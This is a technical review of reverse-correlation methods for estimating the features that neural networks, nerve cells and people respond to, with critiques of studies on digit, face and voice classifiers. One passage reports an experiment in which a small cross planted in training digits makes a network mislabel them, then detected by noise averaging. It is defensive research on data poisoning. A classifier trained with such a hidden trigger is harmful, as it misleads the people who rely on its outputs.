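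In tests of the method on simulated cells with 48-dimensional stimuli, one cell squared the outputs of two filters and added them, the standard model of a "complex cell" in the visual cortex. After 50,000 stimuli and 4,298 spikes, its average had no visible structure, but two eigenvalues were well above the rest. In another simulated cell, two filters suppressed the response driven by a third filter. The average recovered the third filter, and two unusually low eigenvalues revealed the other two.

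To decide which eigenvalues are significant, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spikes in time relative to the stimuli, recompute the matrix, and record its largest and smallest eigenvalues. They repeat this 1,000 times. If any real eigenvalues fall outside the range found in 95% of the shifted data, they accept the most extreme one as significant, remove its direction from the stimuli, and test the rest again, because the range expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions left. For a network given independent images, shuffling the responses among the trials serves the same purpose as shifting the spikes.

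The method generally needs more data than averaging, because even a 28 by 28 image gives a matrix with 307,720 distinct entries, compared with 784 for an average. In the |*u·x*| example, standard formulas for random matrices imply that the top eigenvector needs about 12,500 trials to reach a cosine of 0.9 with *u*, compared with 5,250 for an ordinary template. About 4,000 of the 12,500 trials trigger a response. With that many responses, chance spreads the other eigenvalues from about 0.3 to 2.1, and the eigenvalue for *u* is about 2.9.

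Weaker effects need far more responses. An eigenvalue whose true value is 1.1 starts to stand out only after about 100 responses per dimension. Schwartz and colleagues cite a similar rule of thumb from recordings in the visual cortex, where at least 100 spikes per dimension were typically necessary. Storage is also a problem, since the matrix for a 224 by 224 colour image would take about 90 gigabytes. Choosing noise with fewer dimensions therefore matters even more here than for averaging.

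### A subspace instead of individual features

Suppose that a unit's response is (*a·x*)² + (*b·x*)², where *a* is a patch of fur and *b* is a source tag, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Now define two mixtures, *p* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *q* = (*a* − *b*)/√2. Multiplying out the squares shows that

(*p·x*)² + (*q·x*)² = (*a·x*)² + (*b·x*)²

for every image *x*. No experiment on the unit's responses can tell whether it computes fur and tag or the two mixtures. Spike-triggered covariance finds the plane that contains all four patterns, and chance determines which pair of perpendicular directions in that plane it returns.

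The average has a similar problem when it combines several filters. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with four filters, each tuned to a different orientation. The cell set negative filter outputs to zero, squared the positive ones and added them. The average looked like a round spot with a surround and had no orientation. *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance* also reports a simulated cell with two filters whose average matched neither filter.

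An eigenvector that looks unfamiliar is weak evidence that a unit detects something people have no word for, because it may be a mixture of two ordinary features. Plotting the response over the recovered plane can help, because it may show that some directions matter more than others. If the response depends only on the distance from the centre, as in the fur-and-tag example, the plot is a set of rings and the choice of directions is arbitrary.

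The method can also miss a direction altogether. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, point out that when stimuli are Gaussian and the response grows exponentially with *u·x*, the triggering stimuli have a different mean along *u* but the same variance. The average finds this direction, which is one reason to compute both the average and the covariance. Both miss the direction if a unit responds when |*u·x*| is below 0.5 or above about 1.61, because its triggering stimuli have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 along *u*, the same as for all the stimuli. Schwartz and colleagues say that most nonlinearities known in nerve cells do change the mean or the variance, but this may not be true of a network's units.

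### Patterns that can appear in several places

Image classifiers usually recognise an object in many positions. If an observer looks for the same pattern everywhere, the noise that triggers a response may contain it in a different place each time, and averaging blurs the copies together. Averaging can also cancel most of the pattern. For example, an edge detector with weights (+1, −1) might work equally well at eight neighbouring positions. When the eight copies are added, each −1 except the last cancels the +1 of the next copy, leaving one bright pixel at one end and one dark pixel at the other.

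*Visual detection under uncertainty operates via an early static, not late dynamic, non-linearity* (2010) shows the blurring in people. Ten observers completed more than 110,000 trials in which they looked for a brightened bar among 27 vertical bars of random brightness. Markers showed whether it could appear in only one position or anywhere within 3, 9 or 27. The average had a sharp peak at the marked position when only one was possible, but it spread across the whole display and was about a tenth as strong when all 27 were possible.

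Tjan and Nandy (2006) proposed signal clamping as a way round this. As Abbey and Eckstein describe it, the investigator analyses the noise that masked a real target on trials where the observer answered wrongly. A target at a known position strongly activates the copy of the template there, so the noise at that position has the most influence on the answer. In the bar experiment, sorting all the target trials by the bar's position, whether the answer was right or wrong, restored a sharp peak at every level of uncertainty.

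However, the same paper proves that signal clamping recovers the template only under special conditions. In general, the result is closer to the template's autocorrelation, which is its overlap with itself at each shift. This is because a thin target also excites neighbouring copies of the template, and each contributes to the average to the extent that it overlaps with the target. For example, the edge detector (+1, −1) would come out as (−1, 2, −1), which looks like a detector for thin lines.

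A blurred average also doesn't show how the observer deals with uncertainty. In the usual model, called MAX, people compare the template with every position and base their decision on the best match. This model predicts no negative values beside the peak in the variance analysis, but they appeared at the two lowest levels of uncertainty. A different model fitted the results better, in which a nonlinear step transforms the brightness of each bar before any comparison with a template.

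### One broad template or several narrow ones

An average can look the same whether the observer uses one broad template or chooses among several narrow ones. In *Visual noise reveals category representations*, Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin used a task that separates these cases. A white square appeared in one of four noisy locations (top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right), and people reported whether it was at the top or the bottom. An observer with one template for "top" adds up the brightness of both top locations, while an observer with two templates compares the image with "top left" and "top right" separately, then combines the results nonlinearly.

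Gold and colleagues averaged the noise separately for each combination of square location and answer, which gave eight images. In simulations, the observer with a single template gave equal weight to the two top locations. The observer with several templates gave about 2.5 times as much weight to the location that contained the square, because the template for that location was already the better match. If the analysis had ignored where the square was, both observers would have appeared to weight the two locations equally.

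Four people did 4,000 trials each, and their combined ratio was also about 2.5. The two models strongly predicted opposite answers on only 135 trials, and people's answers agreed with the multiple-template model on 113 of them. In a second task, three people judged whether stripes were wide or narrow while the stripes' orientation varied. The averages again depended on which orientation was present, so a single template per category could not explain them. But the multiple-template model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the single-template one, and it exaggerated the range of stripe widths and orientations that influenced people. The evidence against a single template is therefore stronger than the evidence for the model's particular set of templates.

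Both approaches start from a known signal. An investigator who suspects that a classifier responds to source tags can paste a tag in each corner and analyse the noise around it, but someone who has never noticed the tags can't do this. They can start instead with real images that produce a strong response, because those images already contain whatever the system responds to.

### When the stimuli are not Gaussian

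Real images introduce another error because their pixel values are neither independent nor Gaussian. Suppose one pixel has the value *z*, which follows a standard normal distribution, and a second pixel always has the value *z*² − 1. The two are uncorrelated, although the first completely determines the second. A unit responds when *z* > 1, so its response does not depend separately on the second pixel. Both pixels average about 1.53 over the stimuli that trigger the unit. The usual correction for the covariance of the stimuli divides the second average by 2, the variance of that pixel, which still leaves the unused pixel with half the apparent weight of the one the unit uses.

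This bias doesn't shrink with more trials, and it arises only when the response is nonlinear and the stimuli are unsuitable. If the unit's response were *z*, regression would correctly give the second pixel a weight of zero. With a single template, the average is also unbiased for any nonlinearity that shifts the mean, provided the stimuli are spherically symmetric, meaning all stimuli of the same length are equally likely. Standard spike-triggered covariance needs Gaussian stimuli. Schwartz and colleagues tested their simulated cell, which had two suppressive filters, with stimuli made of only two brightness values, and the analysis found four suppressive directions, two of which did not exist. Samengo and Gollisch show that the covariance method also works for other spherically symmetric stimuli if the investigator looks for eigenvalues that differ from the level the rest share, which may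 not be 1.

Maximally informative dimensions avoid the bias by comparing whole distributions instead of means or variances. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, take a candidate direction *v* and compute *v·x* for every stimulus. They make one histogram of these values for all stimuli and another for those that triggered a response. The score of the direction is

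*I*(*v*) = Σ *P*(*v·x* | response) log₂ [*P*(*v·x* | response) / *P*(*v·x*)]

where the sum runs over the bins of the histogram. This is the information, in bits, that a response carries about *v·x*. A search then adjusts *v* to make the score as large as possible. If the response depends on a single direction, no other direction can have a higher score, whatever the distribution of the stimuli. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel scores 2.66 bits and the second 1.66, so the search would prefer the right one. In the |*u·x*| example, where the average is zero, *u* scores 1.66 bits and every direction perpendicular to it scores zero.

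Sharpee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cell that responded to patches of natural photographs when its filter output passed a threshold. They first computed the average exactly, as if they had unlimited data, and corrected it for the correlations between pixels. The corrected average had a cosine of only 0.14 with the true filter, while the filter found by maximising information reached 0.92 from about 50,000 spikes.

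The main drawback is the amount of computation required. There is no formula for the best direction, so Sharpee and colleagues climb the gradient of *I*(*v*) and sometimes accept a worse direction to avoid getting stuck at a local peak. White noise makes it harder to find a good starting point, because almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one and carries almost no information. Searching for two directions at once is slower and roughly doubles the expected error. The histograms become impractical beyond a few directions, because the number of bins grows exponentially.

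It isn't always obvious when to stop adding directions. For a simulated complex cell with two filters, the best single direction captured about 60% of the information in a spike, but natural scenes are so strongly correlated that a random direction had a good chance of doing as well. Two directions captured about 90%, which matched the true filters to within the noise. The total information provides a benchmark, and it is easy to calculate for a deterministic classifier. If the classifier outputs "yes" for a fraction *p* of the stimuli, each "yes" carries −log₂ *p* bits.

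### Noise that looks nothing like the training data

Gaussian noise solves the statistical problem, but it may give a deep network inputs unlike any it receives in use. Consider a unit that responds when the average brightness of a 32 by 32 patch exceeds 0.5. In white noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, the patch average has a standard deviation of only 1/32, so the threshold is 16 standard deviations from the mean. The unit would not respond in any feasible number of trials, although a patch of sky might trigger it in many ordinary photographs.

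If the unit also responds faintly to fine speckle, the result is more misleading. The experiment would produce a clear speckle template that predicts responses to new noise images well, but we would learn almost nothing from it about responses to photographs. Schwartz and colleagues similarly warn that a nerve cell model fitted in one stimulus space can only predict responses within that space. Pixel noise technically covers the whole space of images, but the problem can still arise with a deep network because the trials almost never reach the region containing photographs. An unreadable white-noise template, such as the one for the image classifier AlexNet, may therefore reflect how the network handles noise more than what it learned about objects.

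The natural reply is to stay close to real inputs. An investigator can take a photograph *x*₀, add a little noise many times, and average the noise weighted by the response. If the noise is small enough, the response *f* is close to a straight line over the range tested:

*f*(*x*₀ + *n*) ≈ *f*(*x*₀) + *g·n*

where *g* is the slope of the response at *x*₀. The average then recovers *g*, which is a local template for that photograph. It can succeed where the global average fails. Around an image with *u·x*₀ = 1, small noise makes the |*u·x*| unit behave like an ordinary observer with template *u*. Around an image with *u·x*₀ = −1, the template is −*u*.

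The two local templates have opposite signs, so they can cancel when averaged over many photographs, which was the original problem. Multiplying each local template by its own transpose before averaging avoids this, since *uu*ᵀ is the same for *u* and −*u*. The result is again a subspace.

A local template also describes only small changes. Suppose that a horse score is the larger of two numbers, one for the tag and one for fur, and that a photograph scores 3 for the tag and 2 for fur. Small noise doesn't raise the fur number above the tag number, so the local template shows the tag and no fur. Yet cutting out the tag would lower the score only to 2, the number for fur. An investigator who relied on the local template would greatly overestimate the effect of removing the tag. Larger noise might reveal the fur, but it would also make the images even less like those used to train the network.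 Local templates are a good answer to the objection that white noise is unnatural, but they cannot replace tests with larger, realistic changes to the image.

### Checking whether one template is enough

The most direct check is to predict responses on trials not used in the estimate. A deterministic classifier has no internal noise that could explain bad predictions. If two halves of the data suggest that a template has a cosine of 0.95 with the true one, it should predict about 90% of a linear classifier's yes/no answers when the two answers are equally common. A rate of 70% would mean that the template leaves out something the classifier does. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against *w·x* may show what is missing. A steadily rising curve fits an ordinary template, while a U-shaped curve suggests a unit that responds to both a pattern and its negative. The test trials should include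 real images as well as new noise, because the speckle template above would pass a test on noise alone.

People answer inconsistently, which limits how well any template can predict their answers. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2005), in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, offer a check based on overall performance instead. They prove that a noisy linear observer's efficiency, its performance relative to an ideal observer, can be calculated from its classification image. If the predicted efficiency differs from the measured one, the linear model does not fully describe the observer.

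Another check is to compare the averages from trials with and without a signal. If the observer is linear, the two should have the same shape. If the signal-present average is sharper and centred on the signal, the observer probably responds to the pattern in several places. The |*u·x*| unit would clearly fail this check, because its average is zero without a signal, points along *u* when the signal is *u*, and points along −*u* when the signal is −*u*. An investigator should first split each set of trials in half to see how much two averages of the same kind differ by chance.

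Estimating the template at several noise levels is also worthwhile. For a linear observer in Gaussian noise, the strength of the average may change but its shape should not. Even so, a change in shape doesn't necessarily mean that the system has switched to new features. *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells* reports filters for 13 cells, estimated separately from high-contrast and low-contrast stimuli. A covariance analysis, modelled on the spike-triggered one but based on the cell's continuous synaptic current instead of its spikes, gave a two-dimensional subspace for each cell. Both filters lay largely within it, so the cell could have been combining the same two directions in different proportions. In a deep network, if the template around a photograph keeps its shape over a range of small noise levels and changes only when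 the noise is strong, the small-noise version is the better guide to how the network treats that photograph.

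## Experiments on image, face and voice classifiers

Researchers have rarely used reverse correlation on trained classifiers. The main studies appeared between 2019 and 2024, and their networks are small or old by current standards. The studies are still useful because researchers can run checks on a network that are impossible with a person, such as showing it a million images, reading its weights, or training a second copy with a known flaw.

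### Digits from a million noise images

Ali Borji and Sikun Lin ran the broadest set of tests, in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. They trained a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole image, on the MNIST handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then gave it a million 28-by-28-pixel images of white noise and averaged the images it assigned to each digit.

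The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits, and the shapes started to appear after about 10,000 images. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back into the network, it classified nine correctly and misclassified the 8 as a 2. It had also classified most of the noise images as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits.

For logistic regression, the same procedure produced averages that did not look like digits, even though the classifier was right on 92.5% of test digits. Logistic regression is a simpler classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and picks the digit with the largest sum. The averages from two other networks, one without convolution and one recurrent, did not look like digits either.

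To measure how much information the averages contained, Borji and Lin used them as templates. They multiplied each test digit by each of the ten templates, pixel by pixel, and chose the template with the largest total. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Templates | Correct on MNIST test digits |
|---|---|
| Average noise from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Average noise from logistic regression | 47.6% |
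| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |

The templates that looked like digits did much worse than the ones that did not.

### Readable and faithful templates

A template is readable if people can recognise what it shows, and faithful if it predicts how the classifier responds. The scores in the table measure accuracy on digits, but they also limit how faithful the templates can be. The convolutional network misclassifies only 0.8% of test digits, so its templates can match its answers on at most 26.6% of them. Logistic regression misclassifies 7.5%, so its templates must match its answers on at least 40%. Logistic regression's unreadable templates were therefore more faithful than the network's, at least on real digits.

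We would expect this from the linear observer model, because logistic regression is much closer to a linear observer. A faithful template also won't necessarily look like the object. For telling a 3 from an 8, the most useful pixels are on the left side, where the 8 has ink and the 3 doesn't, and the strokes they share help very little.

Even for logistic regression, accuracy fell from 83.8% with its own weights to 47.6% with the templates estimated from noise. One likely reason is that it chooses among ten digits. In Gaussian noise, the expected average of the images labelled "3" is a weighted sum of the differences *w*₃ − *w*ⱼ, where *w*₃ holds the weights for 3 and *w*ⱼ those for another digit *j*. The digits that often come a close second to 3 count most. If the classifier labels most noise as 8, the template for 3 largely describes how a 3 differs from an 8, which is little help in telling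 a 3 from a 5.

Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks give readable templates because they extract features much as human vision does. Another possible explanation is that convolution and pooling (which merges the responses at neighbouring positions) make nearby pixels affect the answer in similar ways. The template would then have smooth strokes even if the network's features were quite unlike those of human vision.

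Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the templates describe how the network classifies real digits. They mixed each template into other images and counted how often the network gave the template's label. In equal mixtures, this happened 10.2% of the time with digits, where chance was 10%, and 20.7% of the time with noise. With 80% template, the figures were 21.4% for digits and 66.6% for noise. By comparison, mixing in 80% of an average training image changed the network's answer on 99.4% of digits. The templates, which were made from noise images, affected the network mainly when they were mixed with noise.

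Classification images can also become less readable when hardly anything else changes. In *Superstitious Perception*, Laflamme and Enns (2019) asked a convolutional network and two groups of people, one searching actively and the other passively, to detect a target in white noise. The network's answers were closer to those of the passive group. They then repeated everything after reducing the network's weights to four decimal places. The classification images became noticeably less clear, although the target's shape was still there, and the results of the other analyses did not change.

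### Stimuli that already contain the answer

Borji and Lin also tried more structured noise, which they made from the 60,000 training digits using Greene and colleagues' method with 250 principal components. The templates resembled the digits even more closely, and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. When they used noise from a generator trained very briefly on MNIST, about 100 stimuli were enough to produce recognisable digits.

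Some of this improvement comes from the stimuli. In the extreme case, if an investigator used the training digits as "noise", any accurate classifier would group the 3s together, and their average would be a clear 3 whatever features the classifier had used. That average would reflect the data set and reveal almost nothing about the classifier. Stimuli that contain faint digits have the same problem to a lesser degree, so a clear template from 100 of them is much weaker evidence than a clear template from white noise.

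Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, show that templates can look more like their classes yet classify images less accurately. A million white-noise images gave templates that did not resemble the classes but classified the test photographs with 23.7% accuracy. The average training images, used as templates, reached only 28.7%. Structured noise gave templates that Borji and Lin considered better likenesses, but accuracy fell to 21.7%.

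They point out that objects in CIFAR-10 are less aligned than handwritten digits. That would explain the unreadable templates, since a frog can be anywhere in the picture. It also means that readable templates are least likely for images with poorly aligned objects, which are the ones an investigator would most want help with.

### Why the ImageNet experiment says so little

In their largest test, Borji and Lin gave a million structured noise images to seven networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The best templates, from ResNet152, correctly classified 0.18% of the 50,000 validation images (90 images), compared with 0.1% (50 images) for guessing. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but it has no practical value. Templates from two of the networks scored below 0.1%.

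ResNet152 assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes, so those classes had no template. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each gave all million images a single label. The imbalance was less extreme with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where one class received 484,047 of a million noise images and another received three.

The networks were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, but the noise images were only 32 by 32, and their structure came from CIFAR-10. Borji and Lin did this to save computing time, and they expected full-size noise to work better. The low score is therefore weak evidence of what reverse correlation could achieve on these networks.

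Full-size noise alone would probably not be enough, because classes the network rarely chooses require many trials. Even if ResNet152 were linear and spread a million full-size white-noise images evenly over the thousand classes, the earlier formula gives an expected cosine of only about 0.27 for each template. Recording the score for every class, instead of only the winning label, would raise this to about 0.93 and provide data for every class. Borji and Lin's run took about two minutes on one graphics processor, so a better version would be practical today, though the network's nonlinearity would remain a problem.

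### Finding a planted mark

The planted-patch test is the most relevant to features nobody thought to ask about. Borji and Lin took half of the zeros in the MNIST training set, put a 3 by 3 pixel cross in the top left corner of each, and relabelled them as ones. They left all the other digits unchanged. A network trained on this set performed almost perfectly on clean test digits, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. When they added the cross to every zero in the test set, the network classified those zeros as ones.

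The classification images showed a strong response at the position of the cross but otherwise looked like those from the clean network. Borji and Lin found the same with a c-shaped mark on eights relabelled as nines, and with an H on CIFAR-10 birds relabelled as cats.

The experimenters knew what to look for, but the calculation didn't use that knowledge. The noise varied every pixel equally, and the averaging would have been done the same way if the mark had been in another corner. This is an advantage over TCAV, which missed the hospital tag in Adebayo and colleagues' X-rays unless the tag was on its list of concepts.

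The knowledge did matter in reading the picture. A person who knows there is a cross in the top left corner will notice a bright patch there and may overlook equally bright patches elsewhere. Borji and Lin also had templates from clean networks for comparison, but someone who receives a suspicious model from outside usually has no clean copy. A fairer test would give an analyst a mixture of clean and altered networks, without saying which is which, and count the hits and false alarms. The permutation test described earlier could supply the threshold.

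A mark is also easy to find in MNIST because the corners of the images are normally empty. In a photograph, a tag is harder to find among the grass, sky and everything else that the classifier has learned to use.

The size of the mark matters too. Suppose a network responds only to the complete mark, and each noise pixel is equally likely to be bright or dark. A particular pattern of nine pixels then appears at a given position in one image out of 512, or about 1,950 times in a million. A 5 by 5 mark would appear once in about 34 million images, so the experiment would probably miss it. White noise can reveal a larger mark only if parts of the mark also affect the network's answer. A network that has learned a source tag might well respond to fragments of lettering, but this isn't guaranteed.

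The test shows that an average can reveal a small mark at a fixed position without anyone listing concepts in advance. It is weaker evidence that an investigator would recognise the mark as important, and it provides no evidence about features that move around or have no simple shape.

### Faces that people and networks call male or female

The experiments on faces test whether a network that reaches the same answers as people relies on the same information. Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, began with VGG-Face, a network trained to identify individuals. They replaced its last layer with a new one to classify faces as male or female, and trained only that layer. The resulting network classified 98.6% of test faces correctly.

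The base image, a blend of an average male and an average female face, was overlaid with noise made of sinusoids at five scales. The same 4,092 numbers controlled the noise as in the social psychology experiments described earlier. VGG-Face classified 20,000 of these noisy faces, and sixteen students classified 1,000 each. The network's resulting template had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' template.

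They then did the same with AlexNet, a 2012 network trained to recognise objects in general. With a new last layer, it judged sex correctly on 89.3% of test faces, but its template correlated at −0.04 with the human one. VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but was trained on objects, also produced a template unlike the human one. Song and colleagues conclude that AlexNet used completely different information, and that a network needs experience of telling individuals apart to represent faces as people do.

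Their results for separate scales complicate this. The last column below gives the typical size of a correlation between two unrelated templates, if we treat the numbers at each scale as independent.

| Cycles per image | Numbers varied | VGG-Face and people | AlexNet and people | Typical by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
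| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

At eight cycles per image, AlexNet's template matched the human one exactly as well as VGG-Face's did, and well above chance, so "completely different" is too strong. The large difference between the networks is at the two coarsest scales.

Song and colleagues also infer from the falling correlations that people and VGG-Face share mainly coarse information. But fine scales have many more numbers to estimate, so chance error alone would lower the correlations there. If people and VGG-Face had identical linear templates, with 5% of the squared weight at the finest scale, and people's internal noise were as strong as the external noise, the expected correlation at that scale would be about 0.11, which is what the researchers observed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people and VGG-Face use the same fine detail.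 At the coarsest scales chance error is small, so 0.87 and 0.76 probably reflect close but imperfect agreement.

### Did AlexNet use something else, or did the estimate fail?

A low correlation with people could mean that AlexNet relies on different features, or that a single average did not capture what it does, for the reasons discussed in the last section. In another test, which helps decide between these explanations, the team multiplied 26,902 real faces by each template and measured how far apart the totals for women and men were, in units of their spread. The scores were 1.62 for VGG-Face's template, 1.58 for the human one, −0.35 for AlexNet's and 0.30 for a randomly scrambled one.

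If the totals follow bell curves of equal width, scores of 1.62 and 1.58 both correspond to about 79% correct answers. AlexNet's template would get about 43% right, which is worse than guessing. To match the network's 89.3%, it would need a score of about 2.5.

So this template does not describe what AlexNet uses to classify real faces. Its score is hardly further from zero than that of a scrambled template. It is safer to conclude that the linear estimate failed for AlexNet, at least as a description of how it handles real faces. AlexNet may still use different features from people, but the correlation of −0.04 is poor evidence for that. The evidence for a different representation would have been good if the template had separated the sexes well while looking nothing like the human one.

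AlexNet tended to classify the noisy faces as male, which was an earlier sign that noise affected it oddly. To compensate, Song and colleagues counted a face as male only when the "male" unit was more active than its own average. Changing the criterion does no harm if the observer is linear. The new rule gave VGG-Face almost the same template as the old one (a correlation of 0.99), but the linear estimate worked reasonably well for VGG-Face, so this check is not very reassuring about AlexNet.

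Testing how well the template predicts AlexNet's answers to new noisy faces would help narrow down the cause. If it predicted them well, AlexNet would be responding to noisy faces in a way that does not carry over to real ones. If it predicted them poorly, a single template would be inadequate even for noisy faces. The template also leaves much unexplained for VGG-Face, since its 79% is far below the network's own 98.6%.

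### Predicting how people judge familiar faces

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu et al., 2021) replaced pixel noise with a program that generates realistic three-dimensional faces. The program varies the position of 4,735 points on the face's surface and, separately, the colouring of the skin. Fourteen people compared random faces with their memory of four colleagues. On each trial, they picked which of six faces looked most like the colleague and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. There were 1,800 trials per colleague.

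The researchers trained five networks with the same basic architecture on about 3 million generated images, but gave them different tasks. Three learned to tell faces apart or to classify them. The fourth, an autoencoder, learned to compress and rebuild each image. The fifth, a "view-invariant" autoencoder, learned to rebuild a front view of the face from an image at any angle. For each person and colleague, the researchers then used linear regression to predict the ratings from a network's activations.

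The two autoencoders predicted people's ratings best, about as well as the true shape of the faces did. Skin colouring barely predicted the ratings. Networks that predicted the ratings better also made predictions that overlapped more with those from shape on the same trials. When Daube et al. reconstructed the face that each model would rate most like a colleague, the view-invariant autoencoder's reconstructions were closest to those based on people's own choices.

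However, a model that used 512 principal components of the pixels and no neural network predicted the ratings nearly as well. To distinguish between the models, the researchers made new versions of the colleagues' faces, turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex, and showed them to twelve other people. On the turned faces, the pixel model did badly, and the view-invariant autoencoder matched people better than any other model that worked from images, though not as well as a model given the true shape of the face. On the aged faces, the pixel model was slightly better than the autoencoder.

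This design is stronger than comparing two templates by eye or by correlation. Two models that make the same predictions for one set of stimuli can still differ, and the difference appeared only when Daube and colleagues changed the stimuli in ways the original experiment had not covered.

In Song and colleagues' study, the network itself gave the answers, whereas here a regression chose the weights on the activations to imitate one particular person. A good match shows that the network encodes the shape information people rely on, in a form that a linear model can read. Like a successful probe, it doesn't show that the network uses this information for its own task. Because every stimulus came from the face generator, the experiment also could not have revealed an influence of hair or of a watermark. Daube and colleagues give the watermarked horse pictures as a reason for comparing features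 as well as answers.

### What changes in a tired voice

Reverse correlation also works on sound, and on classifiers that are not neural networks. In *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 women reading from *The Count of Monte Cristo* before and after two nights with at most three hours of sleep each. They cut the recordings into 15-second pieces and described each piece with 22,528 numbers that measure how much energy it has at each frequency, how fast its loudness fluctuates, and how finely its energy varies across frequencies. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, then learned to tell "before" from "after".

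The researchers estimated a template for each trained classifier from its outputs for between 9,800 and 20,000 random inputs. To reduce the number of trials, they randomised only the main principal components of the sound description, using 30 components for a classifier trained on one speaker.

A classifier trained on all the speakers reached an accuracy of 0.77 on new pieces of speech from the same women, where chance is 0.5. When the test speaker was new, accuracy fell to 0.56. The classifier had evidently learned a lot about these particular speakers and very little that applies to sleep-deprived voices in general. A template for this classifier would mix the two, however many noise samples were used.

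The general classifier's templates were also a reason for caution. Thoret and colleagues trained 50 versions of the classifier on different parts of the data, and the templates had an average correlation of only 0.20 with each other, so the team sensibly did not interpret them. Classifiers trained on a single speaker scored 0.86 on average, and the 50 templates for each speaker had an average correlation of 0.91.

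Comparing the speakers' templates revealed two main effects of sleep loss. One was on fluctuations in loudness between about 2 and 8 times a second, which is the rhythm of syllables and part of what linguists call prosody. The other was on the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the resonances of the throat and nose and gives the voice its quality, or timbre. The rhythm of some voices became flatter, as earlier research had suggested, while that of others became more animated.

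A search based on the established idea could easily have missed this. Thoret and colleagues plotted four standard measures related to "flatness", including average pitch and breathiness, and saw no obvious overall change, because each measure rose in some women and fell in others. Nobody had trained the classifiers to detect animated voices. Of the experiments in this section, this is the closest to an unplanned discovery, although the researchers described it afterwards in the familiar terms "prosody" and "voice quality".

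It is less certain that sleep loss caused these differences. All the "before" recordings came from one day and all the "after" recordings from another. As a check, Thoret and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of reading sessions, and these did better when one session came from before the sleep loss and one from after. But those two sessions also came from different days, so a blocked nose or greater familiarity with the task could produce the same result. The high agreement among a speaker's 50 templates doesn't help rule these out, since all 50 classifiers learned from the same few sessions. Recordings from women who slept normally between the two days would have been a better comparison.

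The templates also had little connection with how sleepy the women felt. Their position on the rhythm effect correlated at −0.44 with reported sleepiness, but in the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were only 1.34 times as likely with a real correlation as without one. For voice quality, the analysis favoured no correlation.

### Current networks and vision-language models

Caplette and Turk-Browne's 2024 experiment, which used an image classifier as the observer, is the most recent test on a network described here. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, would be an obvious next subject. Five searches of the web, PubMed and a preprint server found no study that estimated a template for one. The searches paired "reverse correlation" or "classification image" with terms such as "vision-language model", "multimodal large language model", "GPT-4o" and "neural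 network". They did not include CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, or vision transformers, so such a study may well exist.

The nearest result was *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which adapts a different experiment from human vision research. It uses the models' answers to measure how sensitive they are to contrast in coarse and fine patterns. Earlier methods trained an extra classifier on a network's internal activations or measured distances between activations. According to the paper, such methods add their own assumptions, for example by confusing what the model perceives with how well the extra classifier performs.

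Estimating templates from a model's answers would also avoid that problem. Song and colleagues' design would need few changes, since it requires only a base face, noise and a choice between two words. Matching their experiment would take about 20,000 queries per model, plus a test on real faces to find out whether the template describes anything beyond the noise.

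## Using gradients, hidden units and text

The reverse-correlation experiments described so far need only inputs and responses. Someone who has a network's weights can also compute its gradient, which lists how much the response would change for a small change in each input value. With enough trials, averaging noise gives the same answer as averaging gradients, but using gradients usually takes much less computation.

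### Noise averages and average gradients

Let *x* be a list of *d* independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *f*(*x*) be the system's numerical response. Then

E[*x f*(*x*)] = E[∇*f*(*x*)]

The left side is the noise average, with each pattern weighted by the response to it, and the right side is the average gradient. The proof uses the fact that the Gaussian density *p* has slope ∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ = −*x*ᵢ*p*. For each input value *x*ᵢ,

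E[*x*ᵢ*f*] = ∫ *x*ᵢ *f p* d*x* = −∫ *f* (∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ) d*x* = ∫ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ) *p* d*x* = E[∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ]

The third step is integration by parts. It leaves no boundary term as long as *f* grows more slowly than the Gaussian density shrinks.

For noise *n* with standard deviation *σ* around a photograph *x*₀, the average of *n f*(*x*₀ + *n*)/*σ*² equals the average gradient of *f* over the noisy copies. The local template described earlier is therefore still meaningful, as an average gradient, when the noise is too strong for the response to be linear.

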